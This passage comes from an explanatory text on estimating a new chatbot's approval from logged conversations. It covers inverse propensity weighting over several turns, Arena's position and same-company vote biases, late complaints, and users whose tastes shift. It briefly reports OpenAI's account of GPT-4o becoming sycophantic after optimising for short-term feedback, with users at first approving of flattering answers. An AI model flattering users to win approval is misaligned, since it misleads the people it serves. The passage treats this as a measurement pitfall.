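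The old model's approval rate is 58% and the new one's would be 82%. If an analyst weights only the final answer, every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 58%. That is the approval rate the new model would get if it took over each conversation just before the last turn. If the analyst also weights the first turn, the weights are $0.8/0.2 = 4$ and $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, and the estimate is $0.2 \times 4 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.82$.

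IPS can therefore correct for earlier turns if the log has the sampling probabilities for all of them and users react in the same way to the same text. This correction increases variance. In this example, the effective sample size is 31% of the log, and three independent turns like the first would reduce it to 3%.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes developing a commercial social chatbot, takes the simpler approach. The team trained only the model's final response to each logged conversation and accepted that these conversations might not match what the new model would encounter. They reduced the mismatch by using recent conversations and releasing new versions often. When people compared two versions over several turns, the software continued with one of the two responses at random, whichever the person preferred. This keeps the conversation from drifting toward the winning model's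 style.

Arena found a related effect when it started turning 10% of its one-model chats into battles partway through. Votes in these battles favored the response on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores, which it can do only because it knows each response's position and which model wrote the earlier turns. It also leaves out battles in which the user skips the vote, so these votes come only from people with a preference.

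### Late feedback and changing users

A user may approve of a letter to a landlord and find out a month later that it cited the wrong law. If a company closes its log after a day, answers with mistakes that users discover later will look better than answers with mistakes they notice at once. IPS can't correct this, because the late complaints aren't in the log, but recording when each answer was shown and when each reaction arrived helps estimate how many are missing. If 40% of complaints in older records arrived within a day, 12 complaints on the first day suggest about 30 in total. This estimate assumes that complaints about the new model arrive at the same speed, which may be wrong if its mistakes are harder to notice.

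Users can also change because of the product. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. Suppose 80% of users approve of flattering answers in their first week, but only 50% do by their eighth. IPS on a log from the first week gives 80% even with correct weights, because it assumes that the same answer to the same prompt always has the same chance of approval.

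A stable, pseudonymous user identifier and a history of which models each person has used would show the decline in an old log, but not how people will feel about a new model after eight weeks. To learn that, a company has to assign some users to the new model at random and keep them on it for that long.

Such an experiment has to count everyone it assigned, including people who stopped using the product. One measure in *CharacterFlywheel* is average engagement among users who engaged at all during a one-week test. That average can rise just because occasional users have left, so the team also reports how many users remain active.
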